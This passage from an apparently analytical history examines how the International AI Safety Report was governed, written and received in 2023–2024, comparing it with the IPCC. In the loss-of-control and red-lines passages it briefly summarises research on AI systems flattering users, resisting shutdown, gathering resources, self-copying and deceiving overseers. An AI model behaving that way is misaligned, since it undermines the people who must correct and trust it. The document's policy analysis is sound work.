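Of all the proposals, IPAIS came closest to the Report in scope. Both were to cover only the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and leave other questions to other bodies. Some participants at Bletchley had wanted a broader scope. According to the UK government's summary, they discussed the effects of AI on democracy, human rights and equality, and some suggested that these might themselves be urgent threats. The Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues had described in July could have covered some of these effects.

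But IPAIS was meant to last, with stable funding, regular evaluations and confidential information from companies. The statement of 2 November provides for none of these and instead describes a literature review led by a distinguished chair, with a deadline.

The scientists who had asked for rules got less from the summit than the executives who had asked for an assessor. By the end, the assessment had a chair, a deadline and a promise of staff. Some countries and companies did agree that governments should help test new models before release, and Britain and the United States announced AI Safety Institutes to do it. Participants also suggested putting companies' voluntary commitments into law and requiring developers to prove some models safe before deploying them. They agreed to return to these ideas at the later summits in South Korea and France.

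The Report had wider support than the testing plan. Sunak described the testing agreement as one between companies and "like-minded governments". China had signed the declaration and is listed among the countries that supported the Report. Governments commit to little by supporting an assessment, which made it suitable for a first meeting between rivals.

Britain also tried to avoid conflict with the UN. The statement presents the Report as a complement to work at the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and as a source for the UN's new AI advisory body. Sunak said that the secretary-general supported the plan, and Bengio already sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. This is compatible with the Guardian's account that officials thought Britain would produce a report and the question of a permanent UN panel would stay open.

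### The rules of February 2024

On 1 February 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, visited Bengio in Montreal. They named the members of the advisory panel and renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The UK government press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* describes the accompanying principles as "inspired by best practice" at the IPCC and similar bodies.

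The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the Chair far more power than anyone has at the IPCC. He appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, chairs the meetings of the advisory panel, and has the final decision on the Report's scope and content, including the wording of the final version. The only formal check on his appointments is that he should follow the Report's principles, which call for a breadth of views and, where relevant, a diversity of backgrounds.

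Countries' nominees on the advisory panel comment on drafts of each report, although Bengio said in the press release that countries "will all have a hand in its writing". The panel should meet at least twice for each report to give this feedback, and the Secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits. Members who still disagree with the near-final text may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland's nominee did in the interim report.

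Not all the sources have to be peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast for that, but the writers should cite only "high-quality" sources and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. This was a sensible answer to the complaint that AI research had too little settled literature to assess. When the interim report came out, The Logic's *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks* described a review of hundreds of sources, including peer-reviewed papers and other influential writing. But the rules do not define "high-quality", so the writers decide which company reports and unreviewed papers qualify. IPCC authors have some of the same discretion but rely much more on journals.

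Under the 2024 rules, the process should also be public, subject to government confidentiality and security classification, and reports should be transparent about their sources and contributors' interests. A researcher with money from an AI company must therefore disclose it but can still write. The IPAIS proposal did not go even that far. The IPCC publishes its drafts together with reviewers' comments and authors' replies, which the 2024 rules do not require.

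The first report was to come out in two versions, one in the second quarter of 2024 and a fuller one in the fourth, but the fuller version did not appear until January 2025, shortly before the French summit. The British state would own both under Crown copyright. The Secretariat was to "explore options" for reports after 2024 and hoped to announce a plan before the second version. These rules covered only this report, whereas the principles approved by the IPCC's governments were for a permanent institution.

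### Why the numbers of countries differ

Different accounts of the Report mention 28 governments, 30 countries, 32 experts or 33 seats. Most of these figures are right, but they refer to different things.

| List | Countries | International bodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | EU | 29 |
| Chair's statement on the Report, November 2023 | 29 | EU | 30 |
| Expert Advisory Panel, February 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | 32 |
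| Expert Advisory Panel, July 2025 | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | 33 |

Mexico is the only difference between the two November lists. It is among the countries represented in the statement on the Report but not in the declaration, although Sunak said that every nation at the summit had signed. Britain did not explain the discrepancy in either document. The 28 governments that ministers mentioned in Parliament are the countries in the declaration, not counting the EU. Pouget and colleagues give the same number when they say who launched the Report.

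The thirtieth country on the panel is almost certainly New Zealand. It is on neither November list and joined the declaration only in October 2024, but it is in the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. That list describes the thirty nations as "invited" to the summit, which would explain how a country could be on the panel without having attended. Under the February rules, the panel instead has 31 representatives from nations "present" at Bletchley, plus one from the UN. That total is correct only if the EU counts as a nation and New Zealand counts as present.

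Sunak said that every country had committed to nominate experts, but Australia and the Philippines were still listed as awaiting a nomination in July 2025.

Governments and international organisations nominated only the panel, which was smaller than the full group of contributors. Under the rules, the Chair chose the writers and the senior advisers. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) does not make this distinction when it refers to 96 experts "nominated by 30 countries", the UN, the EU and the OECD.

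### Three designs compared

The table sets the Report, as the rules of February 2024 defined it, beside the IPCC and the panel that Suleyman and colleagues proposed.

| | IPCC | IPAIS | The Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | 195 member governments in plenary | Undecided | British government, with the support of the countries at Bletchley |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts and adaptation, mitigation | AI capabilities, their likely progress, safety and security risks | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI |
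| Authors | Volunteers, mostly from government and observer nominations, whom the Bureau selects | Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society; method of selection undecided | Writers and senior advisers whom the Chair appoints |
| Last word | Government delegates, line by line for the summary | Undecided, though experts would lead | The Chair |
| Role of governments | Commission, outline, nominate, comment, approve | No approval role; distance from politics | Nominate advisers, who comment and may record dissent |
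| Funding | UN agencies and voluntary contributions | "Stable", source undecided | British government support, including the Secretariat |
| Access to company data | None; authors work mainly from peer-reviewed papers | Voluntary disclosure, with protection for trade secrets | No special access; sources need not be peer-reviewed |
| Frequency | Every five to seven years | "Regularly" | Two versions in 2024, then undecided |

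The IPAIS proposal has the most gaps because it set out design principles and left the institution for later. Britain filled those gaps quickly, mostly by leaving the decisions to Bengio or its own civil servants. On paper, the Report is more independent of governments in general than the IPCC is, but much more dependent on the British government.

### One disputed sentence under both procedures

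Suppose a draft says that "general-purpose AI systems are likely to help people without training to carry out serious cyberattacks." One government, whose companies sell such systems, thinks "are likely to help" is too strong but would accept "may, in some circumstances, help".

Under the IPCC's rules, the government could object in its written comments on the second draft. The authors would have to reply, and the IPCC would later publish both the comment and the reply. If the authors kept the sentence because the evidence supported it, and it went into the Summary for Policymakers, delegates would consider it in the approval session. The objecting government would repeat its point, other governments would defend the sentence, and the lead authors would say which alternative wordings would still be consistent with the chapter.

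Since approval needs consensus, one determined delegation can keep the others debating that line. The most likely result is a compromise, perhaps "can help people with little training to carry out some kinds of cyberattack". Delegates might also cut the sentence, or record the objection if they can't agree. If they agree on the compromise, every government present has accepted it, including the one that objected.

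For the Report, Bengio's writers draft the sentence, perhaps based on an unreviewed paper. The government's nominee objects at a panel meeting, and the Secretariat passes the comment on. The Chair and the Secretariat must try to reach consensus among the panel members. If they fail, the Chair decides. He can keep the sentence unchanged, and the nominee can ask for a footnote recording a differing view.

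Readers of the Report then get the stronger sentence and can see who disagreed with it. The objecting government has conceded nothing, and its minister can cite the footnote at the next negotiation. The other governments have conceded little, because their nominees were advisers, and an adviser's silence does not mean that their government approved the text.

The two procedures also handle mistakes differently. If the writers overstated the evidence, IPCC delegates would be well placed to insist on a correction, but they could also weaken a sentence that was right. The Report's Chair can resist pressure from a government with a stake in the outcome, but can also overrule a nominee who has found a real error. The footnote is useful in that second case if the nominee knows the subject well enough to write a good one.

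### Independence from governments

The Chair's final say protects the Report from most governments, because no delegation can veto a finding or delay publication by withholding consent. The rule against policy recommendations also helps, because it keeps the writers away from the questions governments disagree on most.

Britain is the exception, because its technology department commissioned Bengio and its staff run the Secretariat, which is part of the government's AI Safety Institute. They recruit the writing group and advise the Chair on its membership, form the advisory panel, coordinate edits after the panel's feedback, and help make the text suitable for policymakers. The Chair can overrule them on any matter of content, but with half a year and a large group of writers, he will depend on them to tell him which comments matter.

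Britain also has a seat on the panel. Its nominee in 2024 was Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, and by July 2025 it was Chris Johnson, the chief scientific adviser in the department that had commissioned the Report. Bengio advised the British and Canadian governments, according to The Logic. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Bengio's willingness to refuse British officials, since the rules don't provide for another government to watch Britain. None of this shows that those officials changed a sentence to suit ministers.

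The panel includes both academics and government officials, which affects how well its members can speak as scientists. In July 2025, China's member was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Brazil, Chile and India also had academics as members. More than a dozen other members held government posts, including the American nominee, a deputy general counsel in the Commerce Department. Officials can explain what would be awkward for a ministry and researchers can explain what the evidence supports, but the Chair receives both kinds of comment as panel feedback. Members are also tasked with promoting the Report's findings at home.

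### Independence from companies

The Report kept companies at a greater distance than IPAIS would have, with its plan to include company experts as authors and use company secrets as evidence. Bengio is an academic, and governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members. One of them, Japan's Hiroaki Kitano, was chief technology officer of Sony. On a strict reading his was a corporate seat, though Sony was not among the leading developers of frontier models at Bletchley. The rules do not bar company staff from the writing group, so the main protection there is the disclosure of interests.

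Getting independent evidence is a harder problem. As Sunak said a week before the summit, "the only people testing the safety of AI" were the organisations developing it. Writers with no right to company data will have to rely on what companies choose to publish about the newest models. Permission to cite unreviewed sources makes that easier. Companies can't edit the Report, but they can influence the evidence available to it, for example by publishing only some of their test results.

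Government testing could reduce this dependence over time by producing results that the writers can cite. But the AI Safety Institute, which also houses the Secretariat, relies on companies' goodwill for what Sunak called privileged access to their models. The published rules do not show how the institute would keep its testing and Secretariat work separate if a finding offended a company whose cooperation it needed.

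### The Chair's own positions

Bengio came to the job with strong public views. In the ten days before Britain announced his appointment, he had published the paper that called for licensing powers and, with his fellow convenors at Ditchley, the statement on existential risk. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) treats such meetings of Western and Chinese scientists, with their calls for red lines and global cooperation, as part of the same effort as the Report. Bengio kept campaigning after his appointment, and that Friday he repeated his support for a licensing regime in The Logic's *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*.

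Bengio has tried to keep his roles separate. In Transformer's interview about the 2026 edition, *Yoshua Bengio*, he notes when he is speaking as a researcher and not as chair. But audiences may not notice the difference. He began his talk on catastrophic AI risks by summarizing the Report, so listeners heard its authoritative findings just before the case for his own research.

Under the 2024 rules, the Chair did more than run meetings, so his views could affect the Report's scope, his choice of writers and the space he gave to risks with thin evidence, such as loss of control over AI systems. A critic who thinks such risks are speculative could object that the person deciding how much weight to give them had just signed a statement about them.

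There are good replies to the complaint about Bengio's views. Anyone qualified to chair the Report would have had opinions on the subject, and a chair known for dismissing extreme risks would have drawn the same complaint from the other side. Bengio's opinions were public, so readers could look for their influence. The rules also require the Report to present the debate objectively and to say where and why experts disagree. The best test is whether researchers who disagree with him recognise their own arguments in the published text, but nobody could run that test in February 2024.

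### One chair or many

Supporters of a single chair can argue that a report that followed the IPCC's timetable would have missed the Seoul summit. The IPCC's two rounds of review take at least sixteen weeks in total, and there were fewer than twenty-two weeks between the publication of the rules and the end of the second quarter. They can also argue that Bengio could settle a dispute in a day, and that everyone would know who was responsible for the decision.

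A chair who has the final say can report a disagreement without first getting governments to resolve it. When governments have to approve a text, a sentence such as "experts disagree about this" may mean that the science is unsettled or that negotiators failed to agree, and readers can't easily tell which. Ho and colleagues had wanted a buffer between the experts and officials who represent national interests, and the 2024 rules give the Chair that role.

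However, the Chair is a party to many of the disputes he decides. He picks the writers, is responsible for their draft, presides over the panel that criticises it and then rules on the criticism. Panel members can insist only on a dissenting footnote. The arrangement also depends heavily on one person's time, health and reputation. If governments lost confidence in Bengio, they would have little reason to trust the Report, because no institution vouches for its wording.

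Another objection is that governments may ignore a text they have no power over. Hadrien Pouget, the lead author of the Carnegie paper on scientific assessments, has argued that scientific independence is often "a recipe for political irrelevance", according to a forum post sharing his article, *The science of AI is too important to be left to the scientists*. The agricultural assessment that several rich countries rejected in 2008 supports him to some extent. But the Report required less of governments than that assessment did, since it recommended no policy and was first meant to inform ministers before a meeting.

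The argument from speed justifies less than its supporters claim. The deadline ruled out two long rounds of review or a week of line-by-line approval, but three co-chairs with different views could also have met it, so it doesn't justify giving one person the last word. Britain could have partly answered the critics without giving any government a veto, by appointing a few review editors whom the Chair had not chosen, as the IPCC does for each chapter, and by publishing the panel's comments with the writers' replies.

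## The interim report and its reception at Seoul, May 2024

### Who wrote it and who commented

The British government published the interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024), on 17 May 2024, fifteen weeks after the rules and four days before the Seoul summit opened. Seventy-five experts contributed. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center led a writing group of sixteen, with Sören Mindermann of Mila as scientific lead. Half the group worked at universities and most of the others at research institutes and non-profits. One of the writers was Rishi Bommasani, who later wrote the paper on NeurIPS and scientific consensus.

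Bengio also had 26 senior advisers. They included Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had convened the Ditchley dialogue with him, which gave more grounds for concern to anyone worried about the Chair's own views. But advisers such as Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund had other interests. Another adviser, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, stressed present-day harms such as bias and disinformation in the UK government press release announcing the interim report, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*.

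By then all thirty countries on the Expert Advisory Panel had a member, although Kenya's was interim. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the panel helped shape the scope and later commented on the full draft, which fits the minimum of two meetings in the rules. China's member, Yi Zeng, said in the press release that the writers had taken up his major suggestions, but he did not say what they were.

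Bengio accepted no input from private-sector representatives for this edition, to avoid conflicts of interest. This was stricter than the February rules required. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony could still comment as Japan's panel member. Pascale Fung advised before she joined Meta, and Paul Christiano before he joined the US AI Safety Institute.

The Secretariat thanked five organisations based in Britain for their comments and support, including the UK AI Safety Institute, which housed the Secretariat. Bengio's team did not have to publish the comments, so outsiders can't tell what the institute asked for. Bengio wrote that the British government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". According to the executive summary, the writers collectively had "full discretion" over the content, but under the rules, Bengio alone had the final decision. These can both be true if he rarely had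 to overrule the writers.

### A new name and a new subject

After the February renaming, the word order of the title changed again for publication. British officials were already using the shorter name, International AI Safety Report, in press releases.

The interim report's scope also differed from the Bletchley mandate, which concerned frontier AI, including some narrow systems. The report covered only "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and only those at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. It excluded narrow AI, though it acknowledged that such systems could lead to biased hiring decisions and car crashes, and it left autonomous weapons to other forums. It explained that time was short and that general-purpose systems were advancing fastest and posed less-studied risks.

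The new boundary was not very clear. A model that handles many tasks within one science also counted as general-purpose, so the report included AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. Bengio acknowledged in a closing note that any such boundary is hard to define.

The interim report covered fewer kinds of system but more kinds of harm than the panel proposed by Suleyman and colleagues, who had wanted it to keep to safety and security. The report also dealt with jobs, bias, privacy, copyright, energy use and the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI. This gave the participants at Bletchley who had asked for a wider scope part of what they wanted.

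The interim report also defined "high-quality" sources, which the February rules had not done. Such a source makes an original contribution, engages accurately with earlier research, answers objections in good faith, explains its methods, admits their limits, and has been influential among scientists. The last criterion is the weakest, because an influential paper can be wrong and, in a fast-moving field, the newest papers have not had time to become influential.

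### What the writers found

The interim report is about 130 pages long. Its main chapters cover what general-purpose AI can do, how researchers test it, what risks it poses, and which technical methods can reduce them. The report sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks that come from widespread adoption, such as unemployment or dependence on a few suppliers. The table gives some of its findings, which describe AI systems and research as of early 2024.

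| Subject | Well supported | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Systems could converse, write short programs and solve textbook science problems, but not reliably avoid false statements | Whether they genuinely reason |
| Cyberattacks | AI could help with some operations, such as deceiving people into giving access | Future abilities; there was no substantial evidence yet that AI could automate sophisticated tasks |
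| Biological weapons | Systems were getting better at biology | Whether AI helped attackers more than the internet did; the few studies gave no clear evidence of it |
| Bias | Well documented and unsolved | Whether developers must trade accuracy for fairness |
| Jobs | AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies | Whether new jobs would make up for lost ones, and what would happen to wages |
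| Safeguards | Determined users could usually get round them, and no method gave strong assurances against harm | How models work internally |

The final report of January 2025 cited test results from OpenAI's o3 model as evidence that more computing power still improved performance, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*. The 2026 edition found that capabilities had continued to improve, according to the Australian government's summary, *International AI safety report 2026*.

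### The dispute over the pace of progress

The writers largely agreed about the recent past. Each year, developers had used about four times as much computing power and 2.5 times as much data to train leading models as the year before, and their training methods had become 1.5 to 3 times as efficient. If those trends held, some models at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times as much computation as the largest published in 2023.

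Some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The interim report attributes much of this disagreement to different interpretations of past progress. One group saw the steady rise in test scores as a real gain in understanding and reasoning. On that view, much more computing power and perhaps a few moderate new ideas could produce systems that match people at most cognitive tasks.

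The sceptics replied that current systems lacked essential parts of intelligence, including causal reasoning, common sense, the ability to generalise from a few examples, and a flexible model of the world. They did not think larger models would supply these. If they were right, reaching human level would depend on conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and unpredictable, and could take many years. The interim report noted that both views might be partly right, because current systems reasoned less well than most people but each generation improved on the last.

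A second dispute was whether developers could keep scaling up at all. Large technology companies had enough cash to spend 100 to 1,000 times as much on a training run, but they might run short of good text, electricity or chips. The interim report also gave counter-arguments. Training on the same text four times could help roughly as much as having four times the data. One company had recently bought a data centre with enough power for a training run about 100 times larger than GPT-4's, although that would cover only a few more years at the current rate of growth. Developers could also improve a model after training, sometimes by as much as if they had trained it with 20 times the computation.

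This was the kind of report Suleyman and Schmidt had said a panel could write before the science was settled. It could show a minister why experts disagreed and what evidence might change their minds, but it was less helpful on how many experts held each view. It usually referred to "some experts" and "other experts", which could mean half the field or a handful of people, where IPCC authors would have used their fixed terms. Bengio partly recognised the problem and promised that the next edition would sometimes be more explicit about how compelling a piece of research was.

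### The dispute over loss of control

The interim report described loss of control as a possible future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they are clearly causing harm. It reported broad agreement that the systems of 2024 were not capable enough to pose this risk, but experts disagreed about how likely such scenarios were. Some considered them implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

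One cause for concern was that systems sometimes met their objectives in unintended ways. Chatbots, for instance, adjusted their stated opinions to suit users, because users rewarded agreement. Mathematical models of idealised agents suggested that many would resist interference, gather resources and avoid being switched off, since these behaviours help with almost any goal. Economic pressure could also lead people to hand over important decisions before they could supervise the systems properly.

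The interim report gives reasons to discount each of these. Most of the mathematical studies assume that an agent has a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over real systems' goals. Some newer models had become easier to control as training methods improved. Even an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread beyond anyone's control for decades without bringing down the internet. The report also notes that several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control and that scientists' opinions could not replace research.

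The treatment of loss of control was also an early test of the complaint that Bengio's public views might bias the Report, and on this subject the complaint looks weak. The Report includes most of the standard objections from researchers who doubt the risk, and repeatedly describes its likelihood as "highly contentious". A critic could still object that a scenario with so little evidence got its own section.

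In its conclusion, the interim report came closer to breaking the rule against policy recommendations. The introduction leaves policymakers to decide how much caution to show, but the conclusion invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that serious risks justify action before the evidence is complete. On that basis it argues that there is an "urgent need" to build consensus and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. Few governments would object to such mild advice, but it is still advice about priorities and spending.

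### Ireland's dissent

Ciarán Seoighe, deputy director general of Science Foundation Ireland, was the first panel member to use the procedure for recording differing views. He wrote both of the notes in the section of the interim report reserved for such views.

In the first note he called the general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the writers had said the future was not predetermined, but worried that the language might still leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and that they would then pay less attention. In the second note he asked future editions to examine the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and how people get information, and to describe the range of regulations that could reduce the harm. He also called the lack of human rights assessments "a significant omission".

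Seoighe had supported the project before publication, telling the Irish newspaper Business Post that it would be crucial to avoiding a late "scramble" to regulate (*UK-led AI risk report will avoid 'late scramble' on safety*). His complaint about tone is hard to judge, because the British government had commissioned a review of risks, and such a review will dwell on what might go wrong. The writers mentioned the benefits but said they had not tried to assess them in full.

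The press release gave his worry more support. It claimed that the report showed the impact AI could have if governments and society failed "to deepen their collaboration on AI safety", a question the writers had barely studied. The same sentence called the report "new research", although the mandate ruled out new material.

His second note exposed a tension in the mandate. The writers had left out policy measures because they were not allowed to recommend any. They could have done some of what he asked by describing the available regulations without endorsing them, but choosing which ones to describe, and at what length, would have been politically sensitive.

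No other panel member recorded a dissent, and Seoighe disputed no scientific finding in either note. The other members may have been content because the text already reported the main disagreements, and some may have preferred not to make their government's reservations public. The contributors write in the executive summary, "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", so the absence of other notes does not show that the panel was unanimous.

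Other members expressed their wishes more gently. In the press release, Bronwyn Fox, Australia's member, called the interim report "brave and insightful" and said she looked forward to later editions including more of the experience of First Nations peoples. Yi Zeng said it was a good starting point but would not prevent every risk.

### The three Seoul texts

Britain and South Korea hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May. Leaders met on the first day and ministers on the second. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, China was invited only to the ministerial meeting, as it had been at Bletchley.

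On 21 May, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). In the main text, the leaders look forward to the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI but do not mention the interim report. It is mentioned only in an annex, which the leaders "welcome".

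The annex is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), from the same eleven signatories. Its main purpose was to connect the new AI safety institutes so that they could share research, tests and information about models. The signatories also affirmed their intention to use "assessments such as the International AI Safety Report" to "guide and align" their policies. No government said anything stronger about the Report at Seoul. The signatories qualified this intention with "where appropriate" and "in line with our governance frameworks", so each government would decide when the evidence was relevant to its laws.

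Ministers issued the third text on 22 May, with a longer list of signatories: 27 countries and the EU. They "note" the publication of the interim report in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), available in full in "The World and Japan" Database.

The ministers looked forward to the final edition before the French summit and resolved to work together on "future evidence-based reports on AI risk". This implied that the reports should continue, but the ministers named no funder, host or schedule.

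Of the countries with members on the Report's panel, Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign the ministerial statement. Seoighe's dissent probably had little to do with Ireland's absence, since the EU signed and the statement is favourable to the Report.

Accounts conflict on whether China signed the statements at Seoul. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* says that Chinese representatives signed ministerial and business statements, but the ministers' list of signatories does not include China. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), published the same day, reported that China was present but not part of the agreement. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) also listed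 China among the participants. China therefore attended without signing the ministerial statement. It had signed the declaration at Bletchley, and its nominee stayed on the Report's panel, so the Report kept a link to China that the summit's texts lacked.

### Welcoming the Report and acting on it

The ministers agreed on a plan to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to develop proposals before the French summit. Their examples of severe risks included a model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deception or by copying itself without permission.

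These are among the risks for which Bengio's writers had found the least evidence. The ministers did not cite the interim report as the reason for the thresholds, and could hardly have done so, because it contained no conclusion about how likely the dangers were. They acknowledged that they needed more data but said that they should meanwhile turn what they already knew into measures. This was close to the position of the scientists who had argued in October 2023 that governments could prepare rules without waiting for consensus.

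The findings also had little time to change anything, because ministers met five days after publication, though governments with nominees on the panel could have learned the contents earlier from the drafts. Donelan had predicted that Bengio's work would play "a substantial role" in the discussions. In the texts, governments welcomed the Report and wanted more of it, but they did not attribute any measure to its findings.

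### Reactions outside government

Many people compared the effort to the IPCC. One commentator on Twitter called the interim report the closest thing there was to an IPCC report for AI. The newsletter *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* described the group behind it as a panel "akin to" the IPCC, and the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin saw an "apparent attempt to emulate" the climate body. In a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio called the IPCC an inspiration. The interim report differed from the IPCC's reports in that no government had agreed to its text.

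Much of the early praise came from people who had taken part. The press release quoted Yao, who found the report "timely and authoritative", and Israel's panel member, Ziv Katzir, who thought it perhaps the most balanced attempt so far to map AI's future. Gilbert + Tobin repeated Fox's "brave and insightful" without mentioning that she sat on the panel. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* quoted only Bengio, Donelan and Schaake, though its headline identified the report's most distinctive feature. *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, from the British trade association techUK, called it a "nuanced analysis" and a starting point.

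Gilbert + Tobin read the findings more closely than most. The firm set out both sides of the dispute over pace, citing Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, as a sceptic who did not think language models were a path to human-level intelligence. It also reported Seoighe's concern about tone. Seoighe's dissent therefore reached people who might never have read the back pages of the report, which is some evidence that the procedure worked.

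Objections to the scope came mainly from within the project. Besides Seoighe and Fox, a member of the writing group described, in Brookings' *Examining advanced AI capabilities and risks*, the analysis she had contributed on how poorly AI systems represent non-Western languages and cultures. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford made broader criticisms later that year.

Bengio had already answered some of these objections in his note at the end of the interim report. He defended restricting it to general-purpose AI, but admitted that, because of the short deadline, it omitted important issues or covered them only briefly. He wanted more coverage in the next edition of the environment and the "AI divide", the unequal access to AI's benefits around the world. He also invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence, which reversed his exclusion of the private sector.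 This would bring in knowledge that only developers had, but also the conflicts of interest that he had tried to avoid.

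## Proposals for a permanent body, 2024

Bengio could promise improvements to only one more edition. The February 2024 rules covered the interim report and the fuller version due after it, and his mandate ended when he presented that version at the Paris summit in February 2025. The ministers at Seoul had said they wanted more reports, but no government or organisation was obliged to produce one.

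In their Carnegie Endowment paper of August 2024, Pouget and colleagues took the one-year mandate as a tacit admission that later editions might have to look different. They also feared a gap before any new body could publish, since it would first have to win over governments, negotiate its terms, hire staff and learn to work. They thought Britain might have to keep the existing process going in the meantime.

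### What scientists asked for at Beijing and Venice

The International Dialogues on AI Safety met twice in 2024, and neither meeting's statement contains a request for a permanent assessor, though the participants were well placed to make one. Bengio, who was chairing the Report at the time, signed both statements with three of his senior advisers, Russell, Yao and Zhang.

In Beijing in March the participants agreed on five red lines, which they published as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, take actions that unduly increase its power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of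 the other lines. The signatories wanted governments to register the largest models immediately, and they wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on an international audit of whether its regulations met common standards. They also asked for better tests and a stronger network of safety researchers, built through visiting posts, conferences and workshops. They did not mention the Report, which Bengio's team was then writing, or any body that would review evidence for governments.

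IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from its September meeting in Venice, calls for "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" but doesn't say who should build it. The statement does propose an international body of national AI safety authorities, which would ensure that countries register models, require disclosures and set tripwires (agreed warning signs that trigger a response). The body might later set standards and check that countries enforce them. The task closest to scientific assessment, keeping a list of verified practices up to date with the science, is given to experts and safety authorities together. The statement praises the first two AI summits for leading to the safety institutes and asks states to fund the institutes and continue the summits, but it doesn't mention the Report, which came out of the same summits.

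This silence is weak evidence of hostility. The organisers had devoted the Venice meeting to enforcing the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), and an assessment body would have no enforcement role. The signatories may also have felt that the assessment was already under way, since its chair was at the meeting.

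Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compared the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 and helped prepare the way for several nuclear arms control treaties. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he had reason to flatter it, but Pugwash is a better model for the dialogues than the IPCC, because the Pugwash scientists set out to warn governments and propose ways to reduce a danger they already accepted as real.

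Zhang, one of the convenors, claimed afterwards that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a credible reference when making policy, but he named no policy. If he was right, the statements gave officials something authoritative to cite, which is one part of an assessor's job. But they include almost none of the evidence for their conclusions, so an official who doubted them would have had little to check.

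The Venice plan needs an assessor more than its signatories acknowledge. Developers would have to submit a safety case that convinces "the scientific community", and governments would apply stricter rules to models above certain capability thresholds. Somebody would have to establish what the scientific community accepts and update that assessment as the evidence changed.

### The Manhattan Declaration

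Later in September, Bengio and Alondra Nelson sponsored *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nelson was a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a member of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries that the secretary-general had convened the previous October. Twenty-one people signed the declaration around the time of a meeting at UN headquarters. Mila (2024) dates the signing to 22 September, while GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* (2024) gives 26 September.

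The signatories begin with the "urgent need for a shared global understanding" of what AI can do, what it offers and what risks it carries. They cite two recent documents as showing the need, Bengio's interim report and the recommendations of the UN advisory body. Several of their ten points concern how scientists should reach that understanding:

- researchers should take part whatever their background, country or institution;
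- work that matters for global governance should be open, including its assessments of risk;
- computer scientists should work with economists, social scientists, security specialists and others;
- researchers should consider risks to future generations without discounting present harms.

The signatories also support efforts by the UN and other organisations towards evidence-based governance with minimal fragmentation, and they promise to supply scientific expertise.

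Seoighe and Fox had complained about tone and inclusion in the interim report. The Manhattan signatories gave AI's benefits as much space as its dangers and made wide participation a principle, which answers those complaints. They also included people from Google, IBM, Alibaba and the Korean company NAVER, whereas Bengio had taken no input from companies for the interim report.

The declaration does not call for a panel, though, or specify who should carry out the assessments it describes. Two signatories, Peter Gluckman of the International Science Council and Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, ran organisations that might have helped. Principles are easier to sign than a plan for an institution, and the declaration had to suit supporters of the UN as well as people who had worked on the British report. Six of the 21 signatories belonged to the UN advisory body, which had just published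 its own plan for a panel.

### Four limits of the interim process

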